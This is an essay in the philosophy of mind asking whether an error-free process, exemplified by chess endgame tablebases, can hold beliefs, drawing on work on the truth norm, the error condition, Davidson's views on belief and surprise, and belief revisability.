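# Can a Process That Never Errs Hold Beliefs?

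## The question and the notions it uses

In philosophy, a belief is a state of taking something to be the case. The belief that it is raining is true if it is raining and false if it is not. Many philosophers think that belief requires the possibility of falsehood, so that something that could never be wrong would have no beliefs. Others see no reason why a mind that never errs could not have beliefs. The dispute bears on flawless skills, all-knowing minds, and AI systems trained to fit a task closely. The simplest existing case is a table of perfect chess moves.

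### The endgame tablebase

A chess endgame tablebase is a computer file that covers every legal position with a small number of pieces. *Verification of Endgame Databases* (Hurd, 2005) defines it as a map from positions to outcomes. Each outcome is either a draw or a forced checkmate by White or Black within some number of moves. A short program can use the file to play by looking up the positions one move ahead and picking the move that leads to the best of them.

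Bojun Guo needed five months in 2018 to compute the first complete set of tables for seven pieces, kings included. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, a post by revoof on the chess site Lichess, reports that the set covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions and takes up 18.4 terabytes. Tables now exist for about 1.3% of the eight-piece positions, but Lichess' *Op1* (2026) reports that their makers do not expect a full eight-piece set soon. Tables for the starting position, which has 32 pieces, are far out of reach.

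The computation runs backwards from finished games. Hurd gives the exact rule in a longer paper of the same year, *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases*. Let B(n) be the set of positions with Black to move in which White can force mate within n further moves, and W(n) the set of positions with White to move from which White can step into B(n). Then:

- B(0) contains the positions in which Black is already in checkmate.
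- W(n) contains every position from which *some* White move leads into B(n).
- B(n+1) contains everything in B(n), plus every position in which Black has a legal move and *all* Black's legal moves lead into W(n).

The condition that Black has a legal move rules out stalemate, a draw in which the player to move is not in check but has no legal move.

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) uses a position that shows the first step. Black has only a king, on e8. White has a king on e6 and a rook in the corner, and it is White's move. The rook mates on the eighth row, so the position belongs to W(0). If Black's king is instead on f8 and the rook on g1, with Black to move, White's pieces cover every square around the king except e8. The king has to go there, and the rook then mates on g8, so this position belongs to B(1). The computer repeats the two steps until they yield no new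 positions, does the same for Black's wins, and marks the remaining positions as draws.

This construction also explains why nobody can improve on the table's moves. Suppose the table gives White a mate in twelve and someone proposes a move that wins sooner. The position after that move would have been found in an earlier round, and the present position right after it, so the table would give a number below twelve. A similar argument shows that the defender cannot improve either. No move from a drawn position leads to a won one, since otherwise the drawn position would not have been left over at the end.

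"Perfect" needs some qualification. Lichess explains that tablebases measure distance in several ways. Some count moves to checkmate, and others count moves to the next winning capture or promotion. A program that follows the second kind of count will sometimes take a rook even though this delays mate by a move. The guarantee also assumes the best possible opponent. Against a weak player in a drawn position, a move that sets a trap may well do better in practice than one that only keeps the draw, and the table contains no information about traps. Neither the slower win nor the missed trap is a mistake if the goal is to secure the best result that the opponent cannot prevent.

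Suppose the entry for the position on the board is a win for White in twelve moves. Does the program that consults it believe that White is winning? A printed railway timetable also contains correct information, and nobody thinks it has beliefs. But a timetable does nothing, while the program acts on the stored information and plays these positions better than any grandmaster.

### Belief, desire and skill

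The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* describes belief as the attitude people have when they take something to be the case or regard it as true. People can believe something without thinking about it at the time, as most people believe that they have heads but seldom consider it. The object of a belief is a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. Different attitudes can have the same proposition as their object, as when one person fears that it will snow, another hopes that it will, and a third believes that it will.

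A desire is a state that sets an outcome to be brought about. Events satisfy it or leave it unsatisfied, but they do not make it true or false. A player who wants to win and loses has an unsatisfied desire, not a mistaken one. Beliefs and desires also differ in what needs to change when they disagree with the world, which is the belief in the first case and the world in the second. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit.

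Beliefs and desires produce action together. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes umbrellas keep water off and wants to stay dry. Someone with the same beliefs who enjoys getting wet may leave the umbrella at home. A single action therefore rarely settles what a person believes or wants.

The truth condition of a belief is how the world must be for the belief to be true, and the success condition of an action is how the world must be for the action to achieve its goal. For example, when White moves a rook to the eighth row to give checkmate, the success condition is that Black's king has no escape square and no Black piece can capture the rook or block its line.

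A skill is an acquired ability to do something well, judged by the standards of that activity. A violinist's skill shows in her intonation and timing. Skill comes in degrees, but it is not obviously something that can be true or false. Philosophers disagree about whether it contains beliefs, such as beliefs about where the fingers go, or is something else altogether.

### What would make the program a believer

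On the most widely held account of belief, believing something means having an inner representation of it and being able to use that representation in reasoning and in working out means to ends. Jerry Fodor took these representations to be sentences in a "language of thought"; others compare them to maps. The tablebase stores something about each position, though revoof's figure of about 0.35 bits per position is hardly enough for a separate sentence about each one. The program uses what is stored only to choose a move. Fred Dretske's stricter version of the account requires an integrated set of representing systems, acquired partly through associative learning, that stand ready to guide behaviour. Bacteria that steer by internal magnets do not meet that requirement, and presumably a tablebase does not either.

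On a dispositional account, to believe that White is winning is to be disposed to act and react as though White were winning, whatever the believer's inner structure. A believer would typically agree when asked, rely on the belief in making plans, and be surprised if it turned out false. The program plays as though White were winning, but it has no disposition to be surprised and draws no further conclusions. The account does not settle how many of the usual dispositions a believer can lack.

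Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if an observer can make good sense of its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. In Daniel Dennett's version, the ascription must also reveal a pattern that would be hard to see from the system's physics or design. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett accepted that a sophisticated enough chess machine would therefore have beliefs. The tablebase is a difficult case for him. Anyone with a copy of the table can predict every move by looking it up, so ascribing beliefs to the program adds nothing. Someone without the 18-terabyte table can best predict the program's play by assuming that it wants to win and knows how, and so will win any position that can be won. Whether the program has beliefs therefore seems to depend on the observer's resources, which is troubling if the question is whether it really believes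 anything. Dennett and Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretationist, were willing to accept some of this, since both held that incompatible interpretations can fit a system equally well, with no further fact about which is right.

These accounts involve error only indirectly. A believer is disposed, among other things, to be surprised at finding out they were wrong, and Dretske's representing systems have a function, which a part can fail to perform. Settling whether a believer must be *capable* of error takes a separate argument, and anyone making it has to specify which kind of inability to err they mean.

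### Four senses of "never errs"

The phrase can mean at least four things:

1. A clean record: the process has not erred so far.
2. Reliability in its conditions: it does not err in the conditions to which its makers, or evolution, or training fitted it.
3. Physical infallibility: it would not err in any physically possible conditions.
4. Infallibility by nature: it cannot err, because of the kind of thing it is. An essentially all-knowing being is the usual example.

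A clean record may be luck, since about one person in a thousand will call ten coin tosses correctly. Even a long record can hide a fault. For years, the standard chess endgame tablebases for up to six pieces were Eugene Nalimov's, and Hurd and Haworth report in *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations* that nobody had found an error in them. But Nalimov's checking program shared 80% of its code with the program that generated the tables, so the check could have missed a mistake in the shared code.

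There is better evidence that a tablebase is reliable in its conditions. Hurd used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a formal proof, to construct tables for four-piece endings without pawns. Every entry in these tables provably follows from the laws of chess, including entries for positions no one has looked at. The proof also makes the conditions explicit. Hurd's version of the laws leaves out castling, the joint move of king and rook, and tablebases in general assume that neither side can still castle. An entry can be wrong where that assumption fails, and Hurd and Haworth cite a composed chess problem in which White saves the game by castling.

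No tablebase is physically infallible. The team that built the large tables for checkers found faults in processors, memory chips and disks as well as in their own code. If a damaged disk turned the entry for a drawn position into a win, the program would choose that position over a better one. Checksums (short codes computed from a file, which change if the file does) make undetected damage less likely but don't rule it out.

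The tablebase that plays chess is a physical copy of a mathematical map, and a copy can go wrong, so the tablebase is not infallible by nature. The laws of chess do fix every entry of the map itself, since a map with a different entry would be a different map, but the map is an abstract object and does not play chess.

These senses differ in strength. A process that is infallible by nature is also physically infallible, and a physically infallible process is reliable in any conditions that could actually occur. A clean record guarantees none of the others, and reliability does not guarantee a clean record, since a process may have spent time outside the conditions that suit it. These differences matter for the claim that believers must be able to err. A process with only a clean record is able to err but has not, so the claim does not rule it out as a believer. The claim might not rule out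 the physical tablebase either, since a bad disk could make it err, unless the ability to err requires more than being breakable.

### Failing and being false

An action fails when it does not reach its end, and a belief is false when it does not match the world. Either can happen without the other. A traveller who believes that her train leaves at 9:00, when it leaves at 9:05, still catches it. Another traveller has the time right but misses his train because his bus breaks down. He probably also believed, falsely, that the bus would get him there, and some philosophers base a theory of truth on the idea that failure always results from a false belief. But his belief about the train was true, even though he failed to catch it.

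The tablebase allows both combinations. Add one to every distance in it, so that each mate in twelve becomes a mate in thirteen. Every entry for a won or lost position is now false. The order of the entries has not changed, though, so the program chooses the same moves and wins just as fast. Real tables with false entries have been useful too. Hurd and Haworth mention an early Soviet table for queen and pawn against queen that contained errors and nevertheless helped the grandmaster David Bronstein to win an adjourned game in 1975. (Whether he relied on any of the false entries is another matter.)

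An entry can be true without leading to success. Suppose White is already in a lost position. The entry "Black wins in twenty" is true, and White's program plays the best move available, but it still loses to a perfect opponent. This is a failure if the end is to win, but not if the end is to get the best result still obtainable. An error-free process is one that never fails by the standard of its end, so the tablebase is error-free only if its end is the best obtainable result.

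At a world championship for checkers programs, KingsRow lost a game it should have drawn, because faulty code misread a table whose data were correct. If the program as a whole took anything to be true, it took something false to be true. So anyone who attributes falsity to a program has to specify whether they mean the stored data or the whole system that uses them.

The first remaining question is whether an error-free process has beliefs. We can describe its moves as guided by truths about the position, but we can also describe them, without mentioning belief, as moves that reliably lead to wins. The second question is whether, if the process does have beliefs, anyone can tell them apart from its desires. A second tablebase could store no outcomes, just one best move for each position, and play exactly as the first does. Its entry for the present position might be a belief that the rook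 move wins, a standing desire to move the rook, or neither. When a person fails, others can ask whether she misjudged the situation or wanted something different from what they supposed, but a process that never fails gives them no such occasion to ask.

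## Whether the truth norm binds something that cannot break it

One argument for denying beliefs to an error-free process starts from norms:

1. Belief is by its nature subject to the truth norm: a belief is correct if and only if it is true.
2. Nothing is subject to a norm that it cannot violate.
3. An error-free process cannot violate the truth norm.
4. So an error-free process has no beliefs.

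The conclusion follows if "cannot violate" means the same in lines 2 and 3. Line 2, the error condition, is the less famous counterpart of "ought implies can", the principle that a norm applies to someone only if they can comply with it.

### Why belief might have a norm of its own

Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, start from the idea that believing something, like assuming or imagining it, involves regarding it as true. Someone who assumes for the sake of argument that the butler did it regards this as true while the argument lasts, and so, in a way, does someone who imagines it. Belief differs partly in that evidence tends to produce it and counter-evidence tends to remove it, whereas people keep an assumption for as long as it is useful. Shah and Velleman think the concept of belief also includes a standard of correctness, and they argue for this from a feature of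 deliberation they call transparency.

Suppose a president announces that another country is hiding weapons, and a listener wonders whether to believe it. Her question immediately becomes whether the country is hiding weapons. Whether the belief would comfort her or please her friends doesn't matter to her deliberation. If she wondered whether to *assume* it, her question would not become one about the facts in the same way.

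Shah and Velleman argue that belief's responsiveness to evidence can't explain why wishes have no influence when people deliberate about what to believe. Wishful thinking influences some beliefs, so belief can require only a loose responsiveness to evidence, which is too weak to explain why deliberation excludes wishes entirely. A requirement strict enough to explain this would imply that a father's wishful conviction that his son is innocent is not a belief. Their solution is that people who ask themselves whether to believe something are using the concept of belief, and so are already applying its standard. People who form beliefs without asking the question need not use the concept, so wishes can still influence what they believe.

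Ralph Wedgwood's claim is about the nature of belief, not the concept of belief. The truth norm could belong to the nature of belief without being part of the concept, just as people can have the concept of water without knowing that water is H2O. *The Aim of Belief*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains his view by comparison with chess. Pushing a piece of wood across a board is a chess move only if the rules of chess apply to it, and on his view an attitude is a belief only if the truth norm applies to it.

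The argument works better with Wedgwood's version of line 1. On Shah and Velleman's version, to call a state a belief is partly to apply the standard to it, and they deny that the facts always settle whether to apply it. An observer can apply a standard even to something that is bound to meet it, as a teacher can mark a paper she already knows is perfect. On Wedgwood's version, the norm has to apply to the process itself, whatever any observer does, so there is a real question about whether it can apply to a process that cannot break it.

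### Doubts about the norm

In *There Are No Norms of Belief*, Papineau (2013) denies that belief has any norm of its own. Doctors ought to have true beliefs about how to cure diseases, but this duty is moral, just as the duty to drive carefully is moral and not specially "automotive". Often true beliefs are just useful to the person who has them. Papineau thinks there is nothing wrong with a false belief when nothing of moral, personal or aesthetic value depends on the truth. His examples include beliefs about the kings of ancient Assyria and the number of blades of grass on his lawn.

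He uses chess to show how a word like "best" can mislead. Moving the queen may be the best move, but if the player does not care about winning and a win would badly upset her opponent, it does not follow that she ought to make it. By the same reasoning, a chess tablebase gives the best available moves, but there is nothing it ought to do.

Papineau also describes a community of "schmelievers", who have states that track the truth, arise from perception and guide action just as beliefs do, but no general requirement that these states be true. He sees nothing wrong with how they live, except when a false opinion does ordinary harm. Papineau thinks a state is a belief because its biological function is to carry information that helps desires select actions. If he is right, the argument fails because line 1 is false.

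A defender of line 1 could answer that Papineau has the wrong kind of norm in mind. A wrong answer in a quiz is incorrect even if there is no prize, and a false belief might be incorrect in that thin sense without being something the believer ought to avoid. Papineau accepts that false beliefs are incorrect if "incorrect" means only "false". This reading preserves line 1 but seriously weakens line 2. If "correct" means only "true", there is no reason to think that correctness requires the possibility of incorrectness. The sentence "two and two make four" is true, and nobody thinks that its truth depends on its being able to be false. So the norm in line 1 must amount to more than truth, and Papineau rejects that further element.

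Cowie and Greenberg (2018), in *Constitutivism about Epistemic Normativity*, point out that the argument from transparency works only if people are always moved to believe what they take to be correct to believe. They doubt that people are so consistent. Hume, for example, judged that he had no reason for his beliefs about the external world but could not help having them. Defenders of the norm might concede that deliberation is only *generally* transparent, but then a loose responsiveness to evidence explains it equally well. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019), in *The transparent failure of norms*, argue that the only plausible truth norm is a permission to believe what is true, and that a permission can't explain transparency.

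Schnurr (2017), in *The Unruly Mind*, doubts the comparison with games. The rules of tennis help determine what a serve is, but serves belong to a practice that people invented. She finds it more natural to think of belief as a state of the mind, as boiling is a state of a liquid. She still thinks people have strong obligations about what to believe, but she doesn't think these derive from the nature of belief. This doesn't refute line 1, but the main argument for it is weaker than it first appears.

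Even people who accept the norm disagree about what it requires. A norm to believe whatever is true would require everyone to know everything, so Wedgwood suggested limiting it to propositions that the person considers. Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi objected that nobody could comply with even this norm when the proposition is "It is raining and nobody believes that it is raining," which could well be true, but not while anyone believes it. Wedgwood replies in *The Right Thing to Believe*. Raleigh, in *Belief Norms and Blindspots*, avoids the problem with a purely negative norm, on which one ought not to believe a proposition if and only if it is false.

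The choice of norm affects line 3. Under a norm to believe every truth, missing a truth is a violation. The tablebase covers positions with up to seven pieces and contains nothing about positions with thirty, so if it has beliefs at all, it violates that norm constantly, however accurate its entries are. Only an all-knowing mind could be unable to violate it. The argument can therefore apply to processes that are not all-knowing only if the norm is Raleigh's, so from here on "violating the truth norm" means believing something false.

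### Why a norm might require the possibility of error

In *The Error Condition*, Fix introduces the idea by contrasting norms, which can be broken and still hold, with laws of nature, which cannot. If fruit falls faster than a proposed law of gravity allows, the proposal is false. But if someone drives down Route 66 on the left, they have broken American traffic law, which still applies.

But the error condition does not follow from this contrast alone. The contrast shows that a norm *would* still hold if something deviated from it, and that can be true even when nothing is able to deviate. If engineers built cars that could not physically leave the right-hand lane, driving on the left would still be illegal.

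Wittgenstein seems to provide the missing step in section 258 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagines someone who writes "S" in a diary every day that he has a certain private sensation. The diarist can check an entry only against his impression that today's sensation is the same as before. Whatever seems right to him will therefore be right, and Wittgenstein concludes that "here we can't talk about 'right'".

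The diary is a problem because it has no standard apart from the diarist's impressions, but an error-free process can have one. The laws of chess determine whether a position is won regardless of what is in the table, and they would still do so if no copy of the table ever contained a mistake. So Wittgenstein's remark supports a weaker requirement than the error condition: seeming right and being right must be different things, even if they always coincide. This requirement excludes only processes whose verdicts are true because the process gives them, as when a king makes a man a knight by declaring him one.

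Christine Korsgaard bases the error condition on a claim about imperatives. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), she writes that imperatives are for beings who may or may not follow them, and that a rational being must be able to "disobey, resist, or fail to follow" any principle. This is plausible for commands, since, as Raleigh remarks in passing, there seems to be little point in forbidding the impossible.

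The truth norm, however, is a standard of correctness rather than a command. Kant, whose view of practical reason Korsgaard defends, distinguished the two. In the *Groundwork* (1785), he held that a perfectly good will is under the same objective laws as any other, but that there are no imperatives for it because "ought" is out of place there. Similarly, someone could hold that a perfect believer doesn't need to be told to avoid falsehoods, but that its beliefs are correct by the same standard as everyone else's.

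The error condition also can't apply to beliefs one at a time. Nobody can be wrong in believing that he exists, but people still believe it. Raleigh's norm creates the same problem, since it covers false propositions that are too long and complicated for anyone to entertain. Nobody can violate the norm by believing one of those, and Raleigh counts this automatic compliance in the norm's favour. The error condition therefore has to apply to the norm as a whole, so that a believer must be capable of *some* false belief. But if a person can have one belief that cannot be false, and then a second and a third, it is hard to see why she would stop being a believer once none of her beliefs could be false.

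### Lavin's objection from perfection and Fix's reply

Discussions of the error condition run together several claims, which Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, separates. His topic is action, and Fix quotes his definitions:

- Logical reading: an agent is subject to a principle only if some kind of action would violate it. Fix takes this to mean that some possible agent could violate the principle.
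- Weak imperatival reading: *this* agent must be able to violate the principle, for whatever reason.
- Strong imperatival reading: this agent must be able to violate the principle through a genuinely practical error, and not just because of a mistake in her thinking about the facts.

A man who misreads the departure board and waits on the wrong platform makes an error that satisfies only the weak imperatival reading. If he knows the right platform and wants to catch the train but doesn't go there, his error is practical.

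Lavin rejects the imperatival readings because they imply that someone could escape the principles of reason by learning to follow them perfectly. Suppose a woman has become so good at acting on her reasons that she only ever acts correctly, and not by accident. She was not born like this and might not stay like this. If there were a situation in which she, just as she is, would go wrong, her good conduct would depend on the luck of not having ended up in it, and so would be an accident after all. There can't be any such situation, then, and error is not a live possibility for her. On an imperatival reading, she is therefore no longer subject to the principles of reason, which Lavin finds unacceptable, so he keeps only the logical reading.

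He also objects that the imperatival readings put violating a principle on a par with following it. If the capacity to act were partly a capacity to follow a principle and partly a capacity to violate it, merely being an agent could not commit anyone to following it.

Fix agrees with this complaint but thinks it also counts against the logical reading, because that reading still treats violation as something an agent *does*. His alternative depends on what a capacity is. Anyone who can walk can also trip, but tripping is something that can happen to a person while walking, not a second thing the capacity to walk is for. Fix quotes Gilbert Ryle, who says that being able to spell is a competence, while being able to misspell is "not another competence but a liability". The capacity also determines what counts as a mistake. The correct answer is 54 for someone adding 36 and 18, and 2 for someone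 dividing 36 by 18.

This allows Fix to return to a revised strong imperatival reading, on which a principle is a norm for someone's action only if a basic error *can happen* in that action. A basic error is one that does not come from the faulty use of some other capacity, such as reasoning about the facts. His example, borrowed from J. L. Austin, is a soldier who hears "right turn" and turns left, although he was paying attention and knows his right from his left.

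Fix argues that the perfectly rational woman is not a counterexample to the revised condition because she can still fail through outside interference. Similarly, a master sandcastle builder might plan for every tide on record and still lose a castle to a wave from an undiscovered underwater volcano. That failure would not show a defect in the builder's skill. The possibility of such a wave also does not make the builder's other successes accidental, just as a healthy person's breathing is not accidental because it depends on oxygen.

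The reply carries over to belief quite well. Someone can reason flawlessly from excellent but misleading evidence and reach a false conclusion. She has then violated the truth norm, so even a perfect human believer can violate it.

Fix establishes that human beings can always err, because they are finite and depend on a world they do not control. The error condition is the further claim that norms apply *only* to beings that can err. Fix does not test this claim on a being that knows and controls everything, since he thinks such a being would have no capacities at all. He also holds that only organisms have capacities. That would exclude the chess program from his account even if it made mistakes every day, so its exclusion does not depend on its being error-free.

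### Which kinds of infallibility the argument reaches

"Never errs" can mean that the process has a clean record, is reliable in the conditions that suit it, is physically infallible, or is infallible by nature. The table shows whether the argument succeeds in each case if we grant line 1 and give line 2 either its logical reading or its weak imperatival one.

| Sense of "never errs" | Some possible agent must be able to violate the norm | This process must be able to violate the norm |
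|---|---|---|
| Clean record | Fails | Fails |
| Reliability in its conditions | Fails | Fails, unless only errors in those conditions count |
| Physical infallibility | Fails | Succeeds if "able" means physically able |
| Infallibility by nature | Fails | Succeeds |

The logical reading requires only that some possible agent can violate the truth norm. People believe falsehoods every day, so this condition is met whichever process is in question. Anyone who uses this argument against an infallible believer needs an imperatival reading, the kind Lavin rejects.

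Even then a clean record is no obstacle to having beliefs, since a process that has not erred may still be able to.

Reliability is no obstacle either, since a reliable process can err outside the conditions it is reliable in, as the tablebase can when a player is still able to castle. Counting only errors made under the right conditions would rule out the tablebase, but it would also rule out some ordinary human beliefs. An adult with good eyesight can no more easily miscount the fingers on her own hand in good light than a verified table can contain a false entry, so she would have no beliefs about how many fingers she has.

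If a process is physically infallible, whether the argument succeeds depends on what "able to err" means. Such a process cannot err in any physically possible circumstance, but it might err if the laws of nature were different. If that counts as being able to err, line 3 is false. But this seems a strange ability to require of a believer, and defenders of the error condition presumably mean an ability the agent has in the actual world. In that sense of "able", the argument succeeds, but its conclusion is hard to accept.

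Suppose a bookkeeper has a device in her brain that steers her to the true conclusion whenever she is about to reach a false one. Nothing physically possible can make it fail. She is so careful that the device never has to intervene, so she reasons exactly as she would without it. Yet the argument implies that she has no beliefs while the device is on and has them again when someone turns it off. Harry Frankfurt used cases of this form in 1969 to argue that people can be responsible for things they could not have avoided doing.

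A defender could reply that the bookkeeper's own reasoning is still fallible and that the device only corrects it when it goes wrong. But the truth norm requires her beliefs to be true, and with the device on she cannot end up with a false one. If fallible reasoning is enough to meet the error condition, that condition no longer requires a believer to be able to violate the norm.

The strong imperatival reading would extend the argument without helping it. Applied to belief, it would presumably require that a believer could form a false belief through a fault in her own thinking. A perfect reasoner who errs only when her evidence is misleading would not meet this requirement, so she would have no beliefs. Yet she is sometimes wrong, which is supposed to be the mark of a believer.

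The chess tablebase escapes the argument on every row of the table, provided that being vulnerable to disk damage counts as being able to err. Fix notes that people can walk well or badly but cannot explode well or badly. A processor that burns out and stops the game is like an explosion. But if a single entry changes from "draw" to "win" and the program plays on, it is doing what it always does and getting a wrong result, which is more like a stumble. Fix would reject this comparison because of his restriction to organisms, but without that restriction he could not resist it.

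Line 3 also has a gap unrelated to possibility. If the entries of a tablebase are beliefs, the program whose table has every distance to mate one too high constantly violates the truth norm, although it never fails to achieve its end. Line 3 therefore holds only for processes whose success depends on getting everything right.

That leaves minds that could not hold anything false, whether because of the laws of nature or because of what they are. A stone cannot violate the truth norm because it takes nothing to be the case, whereas an infallible mind cannot violate it because everything it takes to be the case is so. The error condition does not distinguish between the two, which is a reason to doubt the condition unless the ability to err gives a mind something it needs in order to have beliefs. Donald Davidson thought it gives a mind the understanding that a belief can be false, which he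 considered necessary for having beliefs.

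## Whether a believer must understand that it can be wrong

The error condition on norms requires a believer to be able to go wrong. Davidson (2001), in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, instead requires a believer to understand what going wrong would be. He makes the case in "Rational Animals", an essay from 1982. He had already argued in "Thought and Talk" that thought and language depend on each other, but by his own account many readers remained unconvinced. The new argument has three premises:

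1. Anything that has desires, intentions, hopes or fears also has beliefs.
2. Anything that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Anything that has the concept of belief has language.
4. So anything that has any of these attitudes has language.

### The dog, the missile and the coin

The first premise rests on the claim that attitudes depend on a background of beliefs. In an example from Norman Malcolm, a dog chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple, but the dog doesn't notice and barks up the oak. Malcolm thought we could rightly say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, so Davidson asks whether the dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, and he finds it hard to make sense of the question. He thinks that having beliefs about a tree requires many general beliefs about trees,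 such as that they grow, need water and burn. Hoping or fearing that the cat is in the tree requires the same background beliefs.

A chess tablebase falls further short of this standard than the dog does. An entry may record a win in twelve moves, but the file contains nothing about what a player or a game is.

It may still be useful to treat the chess program as wanting to win. Davidson answers this point with the example of a heat-seeking missile. Someone who knows no engineering may have no better way to explain the missile than to suppose that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. Davidson says this supposition is reasonable but false, since the missile moves as it does only because its builders had the desire and the beliefs. That reason doesn't fully apply to the chess program, because the people who built the seven-piece tables had no beliefs about most of the positions in them. But Davidson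 also says that a thinking creature must have the potential for a wide range of behaviour, which the missile lacks, and the chess program lacks it too.

The second premise matters most for an error-free process. Davidson supports it with an example in which he believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and is surprised to find no coin. To be surprised, he must not only lose his belief but also be aware of the contrast between what he believed and what he now believes, which means coming to believe that his earlier belief was false. That is a belief about a belief, so it requires the concept of belief. Davidson distinguishes surprise from being startled, which doesn't require that concept. He then claims that anyone with the general stock of beliefs needed to believe anything must be subject to surprises of this kind.

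A belief that the coin is there is true only if the coin is there, so anyone who understands what a belief is also has the idea of a world that does not depend on their beliefs. Davidson calls this idea the concept of objective truth.

He admits that he cannot prove the third premise and supports it only with an analogy. A person bolted to the ground could tell the direction of many objects but not their distance, because measuring distance takes a second vantage point. He suggests that a creature similarly gets the idea of how things objectively are by comparing its responses to an object with another creature's.

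In *Donald Davidson*, a page of course notes, Murphy illustrates this with two monkeys that scream when they see a lion. In poor light, one monkey responds to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other monkey now has an example of a mistaken response. A lone monkey could make the same mistake and suffer for it, but could never realise that it had made one.

### Possible error and actual error

Davidson's reasoning supports the claim that a believer must be capable of surprise, but not that it must have made mistakes. At one point he writes that surprise about some things is "a necessary and sufficient condition of thought in general". If he means actual surprise, then a thinker whose beliefs had always been true would have no thoughts, since the relevant kind of surprise involves finding out that one was wrong. But when he discusses the coin, he says that having such a belief entails the *possibility*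 of surprise. A man who has found the coin every time he looked still knows what it would be for the pocket to be empty.

The argument may not need even the possibility of surprise. While the device in the bookkeeper's brain steers her away from every false conclusion, she cannot discover that she was wrong, because she never is. But she still understands what it would be for a figure she trusts to be incorrect. She therefore meets the requirement if a believer must grasp the difference between believing something and its being so, but not if a believer must be liable to surprise. Because the second reading excludes her, it is as hard to accept as the error condition was. The first reading is better, because surprise serves in the argument as a sign that someone has the concept of belief, and people can have a concept without ever having occasion to show it.

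A harder question is how a thinker that was never wrong would acquire the concept of falsehood. It could learn from others' mistakes, as one monkey learns from another's. A community in which nobody ever erred would need some other route, perhaps negation. Someone who believes that the coin is there and understands the sentence "The coin is not there" can work out that the sentence is false, and then need only think that somebody might believe it. Davidson does not discuss such a community. He would probably be suspicious of it, since he thinks people get the concept of falsehood from communication, but communication does not obviously require anyone to make mistakes.

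Davidson also held that most of anyone's beliefs must be true. In a later essay, "The Irreducibility of the Concept of the Self", he argues that people learn and interpret words through things they perceive together. An interpreter is therefore right to assume that what a speaker says in response to obvious features of the surroundings is generally true and about those features. Speakers will make some mistakes, but mistakes cannot be the rule, because a mistake gets its content from the true beliefs around it. A woman who thinks the cat is in the oak when it is in the maple can be wrong about the cat only because she is right about many other things, including what cats are.

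This requires a minimum of true beliefs but no false ones. If a thinker's beliefs went from nine in ten true to all true, they would still have content, because true beliefs don't depend on mistakes in the way that mistakes depend on true beliefs. Davidson even treats error as the exception that needs a particular explanation. So both of his claims allow for a thinker whose beliefs are all true, provided that it understands what it would be for one of them to be false.

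### Surprise without language

Whether the second premise is true depends on how much "the concept of belief" includes. On a demanding reading, it includes being able to tell that someone else has a false picture of the world, and why. Psychologists test this by having a child watch one person hide an object and another person move it while the first is away, then asking the child where the first person will look. Children are usually thought to fail this test until they are about four. Yet children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it would be strange to deny that they believe it, so on this reading the second premise is false. Some researchers use tests that rely less on language and report that infants pass. If they are right, the third premise is false instead, since infants would have the concept before they could speak.

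A less demanding reading requires only the ability to attribute mental states to others. Low-ranking primates seem to do this when they approach food only if a dominant animal cannot see it, and they have no language, so the third premise fails again. The premise might hold if the requirement were to attribute *beliefs*, and not just seeing or knowing, because there is no compelling evidence that nonhuman animals do this. But it is unclear why a creature should have to attribute beliefs to others before it can have any of its own. A belief about a belief is a belief, so the ability to believe presumably comes first.

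On the least demanding reading, which fits Davidson's argument best, a creature has the concept of belief if it understands that the world can differ from how it takes the world to be. Surprise is supposed to be the sign of this understanding, and observers can look for it in creatures that do not speak. Davidson discusses Donald Weiss's example of Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet who has no language and has never met another creature. Arthur twice fails to hammer out a piece of heated metal, paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson thinks Weiss's description begs the question, but he agrees that Arthur has reflective thoughts if he is surprised.

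Infants provide a real test. In experiments published in 1992, Karen Wynn let infants, some only five months old, watch her hide a toy behind a screen and then add a second one. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Wynn found the same pattern with other additions and subtractions, for numbers up to three. Five months is more than a year before children develop language. Other researchers have found that nonhuman primates, which never develop language, also look longer at outcomes that violate their expectations.

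The case against Davidson is that an infant who looks longer when hidden toys are not as she expected must keep some record of the toys, compare it with what she sees, and give priority to what she sees. This already looks like a grasp of the difference between how she took things to be and how they are. Davidson could reply that the infants were merely startled. Longer looking shows that an infant's expectation and her perception disagreed, but not that she took her expectation to have been wrong. A thermostat also compares a stored value with a measured one and acts on the difference, and nobody supposes that it takes anything to have been false.

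The reply is plausible, but it leaves Davidson with more to prove. If surprise by definition includes a belief about a belief, he has to show that every believer can be surprised in that sense, and the coin example shows only that an adult who already has the concept of belief can use it. If surprise means only registering a mismatch, the experiments are good evidence that it does not require language.

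On the trials with two toys, the infants presumably made the same comparison and found what they expected. So they had whatever understanding of error the comparison involves even when nothing was going wrong.

### Being able to change one's mind

Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, argues that a state is a belief only if its subject is able to revise it when she has sufficiently strong, undefeated evidence against it. The subject must be able to do this with the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has, though she need not do it often or at will.

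Helton's argument relies on "ought implies can". People rationally ought to revise a belief when they have strong evidence against it, and if someone ought to revise a state, she can, so believers can revise their beliefs. To support the second premise, Helton points out that someone who can't read Mandarin is not irrational if she fails to correct a belief when the evidence against it is in a Mandarin text. A view that someone can't revise because of strong feelings can still be a belief. For example, a woman may be too fond of her friend to accept that he is a thief, but her view of him is still a belief if she would accept it without the fondness.

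Many people have this ability and seldom use it. *The Revisability View of Belief*, an earlier draft by Helton, describes an experiment on people's views about using drugs to improve mental or athletic performance. Participants tended to choose arguments for the side they already favoured, and their views hardly changed. In a variant, the experimenters encouraged participants to read an argument for the other side, and their views became more moderate.

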